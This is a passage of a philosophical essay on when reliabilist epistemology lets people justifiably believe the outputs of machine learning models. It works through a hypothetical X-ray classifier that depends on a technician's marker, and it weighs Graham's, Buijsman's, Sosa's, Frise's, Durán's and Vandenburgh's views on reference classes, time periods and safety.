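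The patch model might not pass the transglobal test either. A cloudy patch is good evidence of one disease only where few other conditions cause it, and that also varies from place to place. Perhaps no diagnostic sign would pass on its own. Henderson and Horgan could answer that a good doctor doesn't use signs alone, and would stop relying on patches after noticing that most of the clinic's patients had them. The doctor would then be exercising modulational control, which neither the patch model nor the marker-only model has.

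### Graham's reply

The philosopher Peter Graham replied to Henderson and Horgan in 2014, and Buijsman largely agrees with him. Graham accepts that Fortuna is unjustified but denies that this depends on how she would do in other worlds.

The main counterexample to the view that justification requires transglobal reliability comes from animal perception. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, and chicks recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak. This works in the nest, but it would fail in the many possible environments where other things had red spots or parents had green ones. Even cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory are a very different test from the nest. So the chick's process is locally reliable without being transglobally reliable. But it is ordinary perception, and if perception justifies beliefs at all, it seems arbitrary to deny that it does so here.

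Human vision raises a similar problem, even for someone who doubts that chicks have beliefs, let alone justified ones. People judge whether a shaded patch on a surface is a bump or a hollow partly by assuming that the light comes from above, as it usually does on Earth. In a world lit from below, people who made the same assumption would regularly mistake bumps for hollows and might never find out. If the transglobal requirement rules out the chick's belief about its parent, it also threatens many of our beliefs about the shapes of things.

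Henderson and Horgan can partly answer this. A person who notices a lamp on the floor can discount the shading, so the human process as a whole includes a check that would help in some other environments. Chicks presumably have much less of a check. The answer therefore works better for human perception than for the chick's, and it works for human perception only where there is some sign that the light comes from an unusual direction.

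Graham thinks the problem with Fortuna is that her success is accidental. The building she saw yesterday was yellow, but it also had a certain kind of roof and stood on a certain side of the road. She could just as easily have taken these as the signs of a barn, and then she would probably have been wrong about most of the buildings in the region. She was lucky to settle on colour, but once she had, her later successes in that region were no surprise.

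Henderson and Horgan wanted to exclude luck too. The disagreement is about whether a process that works only locally must succeed by luck. The chick's process doesn't, since its response to the red spot exists because it worked. If the requirement is non-accidental reliability, meaning reliability that a process has because of how it was selected, learned or calibrated, then the chick meets it and Fortuna doesn't. Athena also meets it, because her process is non-accidentally reliable in its normal conditions.

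### When success is not an accident

Buijsman admits that this leaves something unexplained, since nobody has a full account of when reliability is non-accidental. The most developed attempt is Graham's own, which relies on an idea of function that Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, takes from the philosopher Larry Wright. A heart pumps blood and also makes a rhythmic noise, but only the pumping is its function, because the pumping is why animals have hearts. To allow for hearts that don't work, Graham counts an effect as a thing's function if the thing exists partly because earlier things of its kind, or earlier stages of the same thing, had that effect.

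Graham holds that things can acquire functions through natural selection and in several other ways, including trial-and-error learning. A habit that a person keeps because it has worked acquires a function during that person's life. Graham's *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012) applies the idea to beliefs. A process has the function of reliably forming true beliefs if its doing so partly explains why it persists. Its successes are non-accidental when it works as it did when it acquired the function, in the same kind of conditions, and accidental otherwise.

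Fortuna has had her rule for only a day, and no record of success explains why she has it. Suppose she stays in the region for a year and walks round every building she sees to check whether it is a barn. She finds that the yellow ones are always barns and the others never are. By the end of the year she uses colour because it has worked several hundred times. On Graham's account, her rule now has the function of identifying barns, and its success is no longer accidental. It would still fail in the next county, so it is no more transglobally reliable than before.

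This version of the case separates the two views better than the original, on which they agree. It seems to favour Graham's. People routinely rely on local signs that would mean nothing elsewhere, such as the colour of a bus or the sound of a particular bell, and we don't usually think they are unjustified in doing so. The case also raises a problem for Henderson and Horgan's argument. They said that refinement through success and failure is what we want, and took transglobal reliability to be its result. Fortuna's rule has now been refined in this way, but it is reliable only locally, because every case she learned from came from one region.

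### Is a trained model's success an accident?

A shortcut-dependent model is in much the same position as Fortuna after her year. Training kept the marker because it predicted the diagnosis. If the marker had been on a random half of the 1,000 images, it would have agreed with the diagnosis in about 500 of them, give or take about 16. It agreed in 900, which is far too many to be a coincidence.

Buijsman argues along these lines that the reliability of AI systems is non-accidental in situations like those they were trained on, and thinks that Graham's account covers them because developers explicitly train them to reduce error. The argument doesn't require the feature a model uses to be a symptom of the disease. Similarly, the chick uses a coloured spot that correlates with being its parent where it lives, rather than a deep fact about parenthood.

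It is less clear that the model's history helps justify the doctor's beliefs. Graham discusses a related case, Keith Lehrer's Truetemp, in which a surgeon secretly implants a device in a man's brain that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. The surgeon designed the device to be accurate, but the man did not acquire it in a way that gives it a function for him, so Graham denies that his beliefs are warranted (Graham's word for justified in a broad sense). A doctor who finds a new program on the ward's computer one morning and believes its outputs seems to be in a similar position. A doctor at a hospital that has kept the program for years because its outputs kept turning out right is better placed, even if the model is exactly the same, because its success then explains both the model and the reliance on it.

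The marker also differs from the red spot in a way that provides the best argument for Henderson and Horgan's side. The model uses the marker because it worked in training, but there is no comparable explanation for why the marker should go on accompanying the disease. Technicians on the chest ward put a token on their images for reasons of their own. They don't know that a model depends on it, and they could stop at any time. Parent birds inherit their red spots, so each generation of chicks sees the same sign as the last. If the spots slowly changed, chicks that still responded only to red would presumably be fed less and leave fewer descendants, so the response would tend to change too. A model doesn't adjust in this way once its developers have finished training it. It also lacks the sensitivity to risk that Henderson and Horgan ask for, because its output depends only on the image.

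So the marker-only model's success did not arise by accident, but it continues partly by luck. Graham's definition of a function covers only how the success arose. Someone who wants justification to exclude luck might reasonably ask for more, though hardly for success in every possible hospital. It would be enough if something tended to keep the correlation in place where the doctor works, or to warn the doctor when it disappeared.

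Graham's account runs into more trouble after the correlation has changed. It distinguishes grades of warrant, which are meant for perception. The lowest requires only that a process with the right function is working normally, so a person can have it even in the demon's world. The next grade also requires the person to be in the conditions where the process acquired its function. This describes Athena sensibly, since she has only the lower grade among the facades. But suppose the hospital where the marker's frequencies are reversed starts using the marker-only model. The model still works exactly as it did in training. If the account extends to models, a doctor there who has relied on the model successfully for years would have the lower grade of warrant for each of its outputs, even though the outputs are wrong for 900 of 1,000 patients.

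Graham can reply that the lowest grade was never supposed to make a belief likely to be true where the person now is. Still, Graham's own analogy against other reliabilists seems to apply here. Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that doesn't make them worth anything to a café in New Jersey. Similarly, it is hard to see what a doctor at the new hospital gains from the model's reliability at the old one. Transglobal reliabilism avoids this result because the marker-only model was never transglobally reliable. But it also implies that the doctor at the original hospital was not justified, even while 90% of the outputs were right and there was a good explanation of why.

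Beddor questions the other half of Graham's view, that a process must have the right kind of origin. In one case, an alien species has evolved reliable clairvoyance. Noramoon is born without it, but an hour later some radioactive waste happens to give her a clairvoyant ability even more reliable than theirs. If her beliefs can be as justified as her neighbours', a lucky origin is not enough to make a belief unjustified, and something else must be wrong with Fortuna's. The problem may be that she generalised from a single building, which she would have had no good reason to do even if barns everywhere had turned out to be yellow. That explanation doesn't apply to a model trained on thousands of images, or to a doctor who has checked its outputs for a year.

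The objection from luck is therefore weaker for the marker-only model at its original hospital than for Fortuna, and the remaining worry is how long the correlation will last. The hospital could address this by ordering its technicians to keep using the token exactly as they do now, and the model's continued success would then be no accident either. But whoever gave that order would have to know what the token indicates, and a doctor who knew that and had seen the X-ray would learn nothing more from the model's output.

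## Which environment a model's reliability should be measured in

The marker-only model is right about 90% of patients at the example hospital, but any such figure is a share of some group of cases, and people can choose the group in more than one way. In 1998 the philosopher Robert Brandom made this into an objection to reliabilism, again using fake barns. Someone with good eyesight looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn. The surrounding county is full of facades, so this person's way of spotting barns usually fails there. The state's other counties have hardly any facades, so it usually succeeds in the state as a whole. The country's other states are full of facades, so it usually fails in the country as a whole. Brandom argued that each region yields an objective figure, but nothing about the barn, the viewer or the surrounding buildings settles which region to use.

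A reference class is the group over which someone counts a frequency. If a person has to choose the reference class before reliability has a value, reliability is not simply a fact about a believer in the world. That would undermine one of reliabilism's main attractions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliabilists hoped to explain justification through reliability, and to understand reliability without relying on notions like evidence or knowledge.

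A hospital, its region and its country are nested in the same way. Suppose the example hospital is one of ten in its region, and the other nine put the token on a random half of their X-rays. The country's other 90 hospitals all use the token as the example hospital does. Every hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are sick.

| Reference class | All outputs that are right | "Sick" outputs that are right |
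|---|---|---|
| The chest ward | 69% | 69% |
| The example hospital | 90% | 69% |
| The region's ten hospitals | 54% | 23% |
| The whole country | 86% | 61% |

If a process has to be right at least 80% of the time to count as reliable, then believing the model is an unreliable process for a ward doctor by the first and third rows and a reliable one by the second and fourth, even though the doctor, the patient and the X-ray are the same in all four.

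Reliabilists want to allow for justified beliefs that turn out false, so they can't use the smallest class, even though it fits the patient best. A class can be narrowed, for example to the patients who arrived today, until it contains only this patient. The share of right outputs is then either 0% or 100%, so a belief would be justified exactly when it was true.

### All possible inputs

Measuring reliability over every possible input avoids having to pick a region of inputs. Buijsman argues against this with an example in which a user can't see an image but has a model's report that it contains a dog. The model was right more than 90% of the time in its developers' tests, but Buijsman thinks virtually any such model would be unreliable over all the images it could possibly receive.

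Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless, like the static on an old television, and few models have an output for "I don't know". Models also fail on photographs that make sense to people. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, researchers rotated vehicles into unusual positions, and a model misclassified 97% of the poses. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. Even a model that does well may not continue to do so, because the patterns it learned can go out of date.

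Yet people seem to get justified beliefs from models like these. For example, a simple model can predict the prices of the kinds of houses it was trained on better than people can, even though it does worse than people on other kinds. If those beliefs are justified, and justification requires reliability, then reliability must be measured over a smaller range than all possible inputs. Buijsman thinks models are not special in this respect, and concludes that reliabilists should use a smaller range for every way of forming beliefs.

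A reader could accept the reasoning but reject the conclusion by denying that anyone is justified in believing a model's outputs. A standard that strict would also make the chick's belief about its parent unjustified.

Using the widest range also does not avoid the choice that Brandom pointed out. An image of static belongs to no patient, so the output "healthy" is neither right nor wrong about it. Even among X-rays of possible patients, the marker-only model's score depends on how much weight each kind of case gets. A patient can be sick or healthy, and the X-ray can have a token or not, and the model is right about two of these four combinations. Equal weights give a score of 50%, but nothing about the possible X-rays requires equal weights.

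### Training data, designers' intentions and normal conditions

Graham's *Epistemic Entitlement* seems to offer a principled way to narrow the range of environments, by counting only the conditions in which a process acquired its function. For a trained model, this suggests counting only the training data and anything sufficiently similar.

Buijsman objects that training data can leave out cases that everyone would consider normal. When researchers stuck a few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign, a model classified it as a sign for a higher speed limit. Its training data had contained nothing like that, although stickers on road signs are not unusual. Buijsman thinks it more accurate to say that the data failed to capture the environment the model was meant for than to say that the model works in its own normal environment and was moved to another. A collection that contains only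 white men's faces may not match any actual place. The pooled X-rays of Zech and colleagues have the same defect.

If reliability is measured in the training distribution, the marker-only model is 90% reliable wherever the doctor works, even at the hospital with reversed frequencies, where most of its outputs are wrong. This measure may describe how well the training went, but a doctor at that hospital can't use it to decide whether to believe the model.

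Measuring reliability in the environment the designers intended works better for the stop sign case. They meant the model to recognise stop signs on real roads, so its mistakes there count against it. But Buijsman finds intentions too fickle to measure reliability by, because designers can be overambitious or underestimate what they have built. The designers of GPT-3, an early large language model, were probably trying to make a bigger version of its predecessor, and were surprised by how many tasks it could do. People who used it for a task at which it was unexpectedly accurate were not unjustified merely because nobody had planned for that task.

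The same problem arises in the invented country. The marker-only model's reliability is 86% if its developer intended it for the whole country and 54% if the developer intended it only for the region, so the developer could change a doctor's justification for trusting the model by rewriting the brochure.

That leaves the everyday sense of "normal". Buijsman tests it on programs that classify faces by gender. One study found accuracy of around 99% for white men but only 65.3% for the group on which one program did worst. All these faces are normal in the everyday sense, so measuring reliability over normal faces would combine the two figures. Buijsman thinks we may well be justified in believing the program about a white man's face, because its high accuracy on such faces is no accident. If so, the set of all normal faces is too wide an environment in which to measure the program's reliability.

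Normal use of the token is no easier to define. The example hospital normally puts it on every chest ward image, while the rest of the region normally puts it on half of all images. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, is much stricter, since a process counts as reliable only if it would never produce or sustain a false belief under normal conditions. The marker-only model fails this standard at its home hospital, where it is wrong about 100 patients in ordinary circumstances, but almost any diagnostic test that doctors use would fail it too.

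### Reliability relative to a place or a world

A doctor treating a patient will probably care most about how often the model is right where the doctor works. By that measure, the marker-only model scores 90% at the example hospital and 50% at the region's other hospitals, and it seems right to rate it higher at the example hospital. This doesn't answer Brandom, because "where the doctor works" could mean the ward, the hospital, the region or the country.

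In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Ernest Sosa accepts that there is no single answer and makes justification relative to an environment. Sosa defines an intellectual virtue as a disposition to be right about a certain field of propositions, under certain conditions, in a certain environment. For example, someone might judge the colours and shapes of objects correctly in good light at arm's length on the surface of the Earth. A disposition may be a virtue relative to one environment but not another, and a person who leaves the first environment still has the virtue relative to it.

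Sosa adds that an environment is a complex set of properties, only some of them spatial or temporal. On this view, the marker-only model's environment is any hospital where the token occurs with the disease in the right proportions. This includes 91 of the country's 100 hospitals and excludes the nine nearest ones. Defining the environment this way is better than defining it by distance, because it identifies the property on which the model's success depends.

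An environment can be defined so specifically that any process succeeds in it. Sosa guards against this by comparing the believer with a group, normally other people. A belief doesn't count as virtuous if the believer's ability is grossly inferior to the group's, for instance because it works only in a very restricted environment. If only the example hospital used the token in this way, a doctor who depended on the model would compare badly with radiologists who can read X-rays from almost anywhere. The doctor would compare less badly in the invented country. So whether the doctor's belief is justified would again depend partly on what happens in other hospitals, which was the problem with counting every use of a model.

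Sosa (1993) and Juan Comesaña (2002) developed a related idea to address the case of Renée, the victim of the demon who makes everyone's perceptions false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Comesaña holds that "Renée is justified" can mean either that her way of forming beliefs is reliable in our world, which is true, or that it is reliable in her own world, which is false. This view, called indexical reliabilism, would explain why people are inclined both to call her justified and to deny it.

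*A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* (Zaar 2024) criticizes the view but counts it among the more promising replies to the demon problem. *Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo gênio maligno* (Faria 2017) finds an appeal to normal conditions more plausible.

Indexing justification to worlds may help with the demon case, but it can't settle which hospital to measure the model's reliability in, because the hospitals are all in the same world. Buijsman points out more generally that choosing a world still leaves open which cases within it to count. If we indexed to hospitals instead, a doctor at the hospital with reversed frequencies would be justified relative to the example hospital, where the model is right 90% of the time, and unjustified relative to their own, where it is right 10% of the time. Both statements could be true, and the doctor would still have to decide whether to believe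 the output.

### Counting only similar conclusions

Buijsman's proposal narrows the range by the content of the belief and by the input. It also requires the success to be non-accidental.

The restriction on content exists because a process can be good at one kind of conclusion and poor at another. A young bird may be good at spotting its parents and bad at spotting predators. Image models are good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but particularly bad at screens and printers. Someone deciding whether to believe that a picture contains a printer should therefore look at how well the model does with printers.

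At the example hospital, the marker-only model is right for 90% of all patients, but only 69% of its "sick" outputs are right, compared with 97% of its "healthy" ones. A doctor who believes a "sick" output because the model is "90% reliable" is relying on a figure that is high mostly because of healthy patients. In the clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, the model is still right for 90% of patients, but only 32% of its "sick" outputs are right, so a "sick" output there is more likely to be false than true. The overall figure misses this difference, but counting only similar conclusions reveals it. A reliabilist who ignores content would have to say that a doctor who believes a "sick" output at the clinic is as justified as one who does so at the hospital.

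Buijsman's restriction includes not only the cases where the model concludes "sick" but also those where it should have and didn't. At the example hospital, the model outputs "sick" for 260 patients and misses another 20 who are sick. It is right about 180 of these 280, or 64%. The corresponding figure for "healthy" is 720 of 820, or 88%.

Including the missed cases makes sense when judging someone's ability to detect a disease but less sense when judging a particular belief. A cautious model might output "sick" for 80 of 200 sick patients and for no healthy ones. Every "sick" output would be right, yet the model would score only 40% on Buijsman's measure. It would be strange to tell a doctor that a belief based on one of those 80 outputs was unjustified because the model had missed other patients. For a belief that a patient is sick, the share of "sick" outputs that are right seems the better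 measure.

### Counting only similar inputs

The restriction on inputs keeps only cases that are close enough to the actual one. Buijsman borrows a way of measuring closeness from research on explaining models' decisions, and gives this example for inputs x and x′ made up of several features:

distance = sum over all features of |difference between x and x′ in that feature| / typical spread of that feature

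A feature's typical spread is the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing each difference by this spread keeps features with large numbers from dominating the total distance. If two loan applicants differ by 10 years in age and $10,000 in income, and the typical spreads are 10 years and $20,000, the distance between them is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

With faces, this gives the result Buijsman wants. The faces closest to a white man's are mostly those of other white men, for whom the gender classifier is accurate, whereas it makes many errors in the range around an African-American woman's face. The same program can therefore justify a belief about one person but not about another. The range includes only plausible changes, so the program's performance on a man with a third eye doesn't count towards its reliability.

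Buijsman also requires that the range have some minimum size and that nobody choose it by looking at where the process succeeds. A person who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, since 2 + 2 is also 4. This method would be perfectly reliable over a range containing only that problem, but not over one that includes the neighbouring numbers.

The token is a problem for this proposal. On an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a token of 30 by 30 pixels covers less than a thousandth of the image, whereas another patient's X-ray would differ a little almost everywhere. So if we measure similarity by counting changed pixels, the X-rays most similar to that of a sick patient on the chest ward include the same X-ray with the token erased. The marker-only model would wrongly output "healthy" for it.

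Dividing each pixel's difference by its typical spread between patients doesn't obviously help. It gives a bright token in the corner of the image more weight, because the corner varies little between patients. But if the typical spread there is 2 levels of brightness and the token is 200 levels brighter than the background, erasing it adds 100 for each of its 900 pixels, a distance of 90,000. Two patients whose X-rays differed by one typical spread in each of the image's million pixels would be 1,000,000 apart.

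If the range around a sick patient's X-ray contains equal numbers of versions with and without the token, the model gets half of them right. It is then unreliable even at the example hospital, where it has been right for nine patients in ten. DeGrave and colleagues' edited X-rays suggest that real models could fail in the same way.

Holding the token fixed would match how Buijsman's proposal treats the chick. Buijsman excludes cases where the parent's spot is not red, partly because the chick's process uses red. If that reason were sufficient, it would also rule out varying the token, or whatever feature any other shortcut relies on. What each process uses would then in effect determine how it is tested, which conflicts with the demand to choose the range independently of where the process succeeds.

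Buijsman's better reason is that a green spot is implausible, whereas a slightly different beak shape is not. Fortuna's rule fails by this standard, since barns come in many colours and a change of colour seems fairly small. The marker-only model appears to fail too, because 740 of the example hospital's 1,000 X-rays have no token.

However, plausibility could depend on how often cases occur or only on how similar the images are. An X-ray without a token is a plausible image, but sick patients without one are much less common, at 20 of 200 in the example hospital and 100 of 200 in the region's others. If Buijsman weighs cases by how often they occur, the model does well at the first hospital and badly at the others, but the range of cases then depends on the hospital, which leaves Brandom's question unanswered. Weighing cases only by image similarity removes that dependence, and the model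 is then unreliable everywhere.

The second option fits better with Buijsman's claim that the range should ignore the circumstances in which people use the process. It implies that nobody is ever justified in believing a model that reads tokens, a verdict some readers will welcome. But it measures how well the model would survive a change to the image, whereas reliabilists began with how often users end up with the truth. At the example hospital, the model does help a radiologist who reads anonymous images, and no images arrive with the token erased.

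The candidates compare as follows for a doctor who believes a "sick" output about a patient who is in fact sick.

| Range | At the example hospital | Where the token is on a random half of images |
|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs | No definite figure; 50% with equal weights | The same |
| Training distribution | 90% | 90% |
| Designers' intentions, if national | 86% | 86% |
| Normal conditions | Depends on which use of the token is normal | The same |
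| One whole world | No separate figure for this hospital | No separate figure for this hospital |
| Place of use, all outputs | 90% | 50% |
| Place of use, "sick" outputs only | 69% | 20% |
| Similar inputs, token may vary | About 50% | About 50% |

Reliability is best measured in the place of use, counting only outputs of the same kind. Unlike the other options, this measure reflects changes in both the token's use and prevalence. It also makes the choice between ward and hospital matter less, because all the example hospital's "sick" outputs concern patients on the ward, so both give 69%. The choice between hospital and region still matters, since the figures are 69% and 23%. A doctor who knows which hospital an X-ray came from has a good reason to use the smaller group, which someone who knows only the region lacks. But this reason depends on what the person knows, so Brandom was right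 that the facts about the model alone don't supply it.

### A narrower description of the process

Reliabilists could keep the same range and describe the process more narrowly, as "believing the model at this hospital" instead of "believing the model". This runs into the generality problem, the long-standing difficulty of deciding which description of a process to use when judging its reliability. Buijsman replies that most proposed solutions don't distinguish between hospitals, because they classify processes by what goes on in the believer's mind or by how ordinary people would describe them, and a doctor who reads "sick" on a screen and believes it does the same thing in every hospital. The philosopher James Beebe's solution allows finer distinctions because it divides processes by any factor that affects how often they succeed, but critics argue that the divisions then continue until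 each process yields only true beliefs or only false ones. The narrow description is more natural for a doctor who believes the output because the model has done well at this hospital, since the hospital is then part of the doctor's reasons.

### Which period counts

A model's reliability can change over time even if it stays in the same hospital. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that reliabilists need to specify the period over which reliability is measured, and that no way of doing so works. He calls this the temporality problem. One of his examples is storm forecasting, which has improved with technology but might get worse if the climate becomes more erratic.

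Frise distinguishes five possible answers. To compare them, suppose the example hospital uses the marker-only model for ten years. The technicians use the token as before for the first four years, then start putting it on a random half of all images. The model is correct for 90% of patients before the change and 50% after it. The threshold is again 80%.

| Frise's name | What has to be good enough | Second year | One year after the change |
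|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The record to date, at every moment of the model's use | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Opportune | The total record at one chosen time, here the end of year ten | Unreliable (66%) | Unreliable (66%) |
| Period | The record in one fixed period, here the first four years | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (90%) |
| Historical | The record to date | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (82%) |
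| Proximate | The record near the time in question, here six months either side | Reliable (90%) | Unreliable (50%) |

Under the enduring standard, the model is unreliable from its first day because its record will eventually fall below 80%. Under the historical standard, it remains reliable for 16 months after the token stops being informative, because four good years keep its overall record above 80%. Only the proximate standard gives sensible results in both columns, but because its period extends six months into the future, the share drops below 80% three months before the technicians change anything. Counting only the previous twelve months would make the verdict three months late instead. A shorter period reduces the error, but if it covers only a single output, reliability is again the same as truth.

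Frise has three objections meant to work against any choice of period. The first starts from a point everyone accepts, that guesses are unjustified. A reliabilist could deduce from this that guessing has not mostly led to true beliefs during the relevant period. But our distant ancestors may often have guessed well because their senses were unconsciously guiding them, and nobody should be able to rule that out by reasoning alone.

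This objection has less force against models than against guessing or perception, because no doctor should be certain, before checking, that the marker-only model justifies beliefs. Only a doctor who was certain of this could deduce from it, absurdly, that the technicians had not changed their habits.

Frise also objects that a single belief can make too much difference. If the model has been right about exactly 800 of 1,000 patients, one more mistake brings its accuracy below the 80% threshold, and every belief based on it loses its justification. If its accuracy keeps crossing that threshold, beliefs formed in the same way on successive days could be justified, unjustified and justified again, without the doctor noticing any change.

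Both objections assume that reliability is a count of actual outputs. A reliabilist could instead use the probability that an output is right, given how the technicians currently use the token. That probability is 90% until the change and 50% afterwards, and one patient's unlucky result doesn't change it. Frise considers such views and replies that people would still need to know which period's results to use to estimate the probability. They would, but this is a more ordinary problem. A hospital that knows when its technicians changed their habits can use the results since then. If the habits drift slowly, a statistician has to decide, as in other forecasts, how much older data to include, since it enlarges the sample but may be out of date.

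Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, defends reliabilism more directly. Tolly argues that reliabilists can adopt principled and reasonable time periods that answer every version of Frise's argument with only plausible premises. The other versions, in Tolly's view, depend on controversial premises that are either unmotivated or restate old disputes about reliabilism, so the problem is no new reason to abandon the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that ordinary people largely agree on which times matter, as they seem to agree on how to describe processes. Nobody appears to have tested this for models.

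A doctor who accepted a "sick" output in the third year may still hold that belief when the technicians change their habits in the fifth. Frise works mainly with the view that the belief then loses its justification, but notes the alternative that a belief keeps the status it had when it was formed. The alternative is more sensible here, because the change affects new X-rays and leaves the old one as good a guide as it was.

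During the Covid-19 pandemic, some correlations that models relied on broke down, while the models stayed the same. Buijsman describes programs that had accurately predicted how much stock shops would need, until customers suddenly started buying far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. Then many honest customers began making such purchases too, so such a purchase's likelihood ratio for fraud fell. A bank that judged its detector by its entire past record could have kept trusting those alerts long after they had lost most of their value as evidence.

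## Whether reliability in one environment is enough for knowledge

Suppose a doctor at the example hospital has used the marker-only model for years. The technicians have kept to their habits, so 90% of the outputs have been right throughout, and the doctor has never heard of the marker. One group of philosophers holds that such a record can justify the doctor in believing the model's outputs, provided the model passes some further checks. Others accept that the belief may be justified but deny that the doctor knows whether the patient is sick.

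### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced computational reliabilism in 2018 to explain when people may believe the results of computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. The view applies Goldman's process reliabilism to programs, so the user doesn't have to know how they work inside. Durán later extended it to machine learning.

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that people who rely on machine learning already take this attitude, mostly without noticing. They add that people have to restrict the domains in which they count a model as reliable. Dragonflies, one of their examples, find water by the way water polarises light. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck. The method presumably works very well where there is no oil.

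A user can't observe reliability directly, so the theory needs ways of recognising it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists four that Durán and Formanek named: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sorts a longer list of "reliability indicators" into three types. Technical performance includes accuracy, tests on unfamiliar data and tolerance to a change of domain. Scientific practice includes the skill of the experts involved and the program's fit with established knowledge. Social indicators cover debate, replication and testing by other people. No indicator is decisive, and the weight of each depends on the context.

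Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it has a propensity to produce mostly true outputs, regardless of its record so far. But a propensity has to be judged over some range of cases, and the definition Durán borrows from the philosopher William Alston requires only that this range be "appropriate". Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one context and not in another. The example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for diagnosing and treating cancer. It succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnosis.

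### What the indicators imply about the marker

The marker-only model does well on several of these indicators. It passes validation at the example hospital and has a long history of success there. Robustness analysis would expose it only if the test included a hospital that uses the token differently. A radiologist who knew about the marker would object to the model, but in this case nobody knows about it.

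The remaining indicator is fit with established knowledge, and Durán's main example suggests that it could outweigh a high score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954, so it clearly separated the two groups well, although Durán mistakenly takes the figure to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This check could not have ruled out a shortcut, because random labels also destroy the correlation between a shortcut and the label.

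Durán judges the network unreliable however accurate it is, because it uses neither the laws that determine who counts as a criminal nor the psychology and study of social conditions needed to explain crime. Many readers will agree that nobody should believe its outputs, but this reason is hard to reconcile with defining a reliable algorithm as one that is mostly right. If the indicators are only evidence of how often a program is right, a large, careful count of its correct and incorrect outputs where it is used should be able to override them. If they are additional requirements, justification takes more than reliability, and the theory is no longer a simple form of reliabilism. Grote and colleagues similarly worry that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it should provide, a better understanding of when a model deserves belief.

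Even as an additional requirement, fit with established knowledge may not exclude the marker-only model. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, an earlier manuscript by Durán, allows two ways of meeting it. Either the algorithm implements accepted science, or people assess its outputs against accepted science. Durán imagines a program with no biomedical knowledge built in that proposes an arthritis drug for Covid-19. Researchers shouldn't accept the proposal at face value, but they could accept it after finding that it agrees with what they know about the drug's effects. The face classifier meets the requirement in neither way. The marker-only model fails the first but could pass the second, since doctors can compare a "sick" output with the patient's blood tests and symptoms. However, much of the justification would then come from that comparison.

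Another possible indicator is complementarity, meaning that a person and a program do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes adding it to the theory. The marker-only model can pass this test too. Suppose the radiologist in the other building calls a patient sick whenever there is a cloudy patch in the lung, and is correct for 78% of patients. The model alone is correct for 90%, and someone who combines the two sensibly is correct for 91%. They complement each other because the model's shortcut uses the corner of the image, where the radiologist never looks. The ward doctor, who already takes the ward into account, gains nothing from the same model.

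Schmidt and Blatt would expect this difference between the two users. They argue that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in someone's belief, including what that person does with the output. If a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for how often a process must be right, and they think the threshold should depend on the moral stakes. The threshold matters a lot for the marker-only model, since 97% of its "healthy" outputs are right but only 69% of its "sick" ones. A doctor who believes a "healthy" output has a fair claim to justified belief, but would do better to treat a "sick" output as a reason for another test. That use is closer to the more modest claim in *Epistemology gives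 a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use outputs in further deliberation.

### Justified belief without knowledge

Vandenburgh argues that trusting a model requires knowledge as well as justified belief. Someone who happens to glance at a stopped clock at 8:14, the time it shows, has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't know the time, because the clock is right only by luck. Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used such cases in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

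The Covid-19 detector that depends partly on the space above patients' shoulders seems to be right by luck in a similar way. But Vandenburgh notices that reading a clock is a good method that fails because of an unlucky environment, whereas the detector's method itself depends on luck. This is why Vandenburgh turns to the Blue Bus case.

Most people think a court shouldn't hold the bus company liable, or even stop looking for witnesses, based on its market share alone. A common explanation is that people need knowledge before they close an inquiry or act on its result. Vandenburgh applies this to models, arguing that if a model's outputs give only justified belief, users shouldn't believe them without further inquiry, and the model isn't trustworthy.

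The explanation is less convincing for medicine than for courts. A doctor may reasonably give a cheap and harmless drug to a patient with a 69% probability of being sick, without claiming to know that the patient is sick. Punishing a company is different because it assigns blame. But Vandenburgh is concerned with a strong kind of trust, where the user treats the model's output as sufficient for belief. A doctor who uses the marker-only model as one of several pieces of evidence doesn't trust it in that sense, and can accept Vandenburgh's argument without changing how they practice.

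### Safety

Vandenburgh makes the idea of luck more precise with the safety condition, which several philosophers, including Sosa, have defended as a requirement on knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every similar situation where the person still holds it. The belief about the time is unsafe because the person could easily have looked at the clock a minute later. The belief about the bus company is unsafe because another company's bus could easily have caused the crash, and the market share would have been the same.

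Vandenburgh applies this to shortcuts with an example from Makar and colleagues, a model that distinguishes gulls from warblers. Gulls usually appear in front of water. Suppose the model correctly identifies a gull, and we then replace the gull with a warbler but keep the water. If the model still answers "gull", its original answer was unsafe, because the same answer is false for a similar image. Vandenburgh points out that such a model could be very reliable in the real world, where gulls and water do occur together, and still fail this test.

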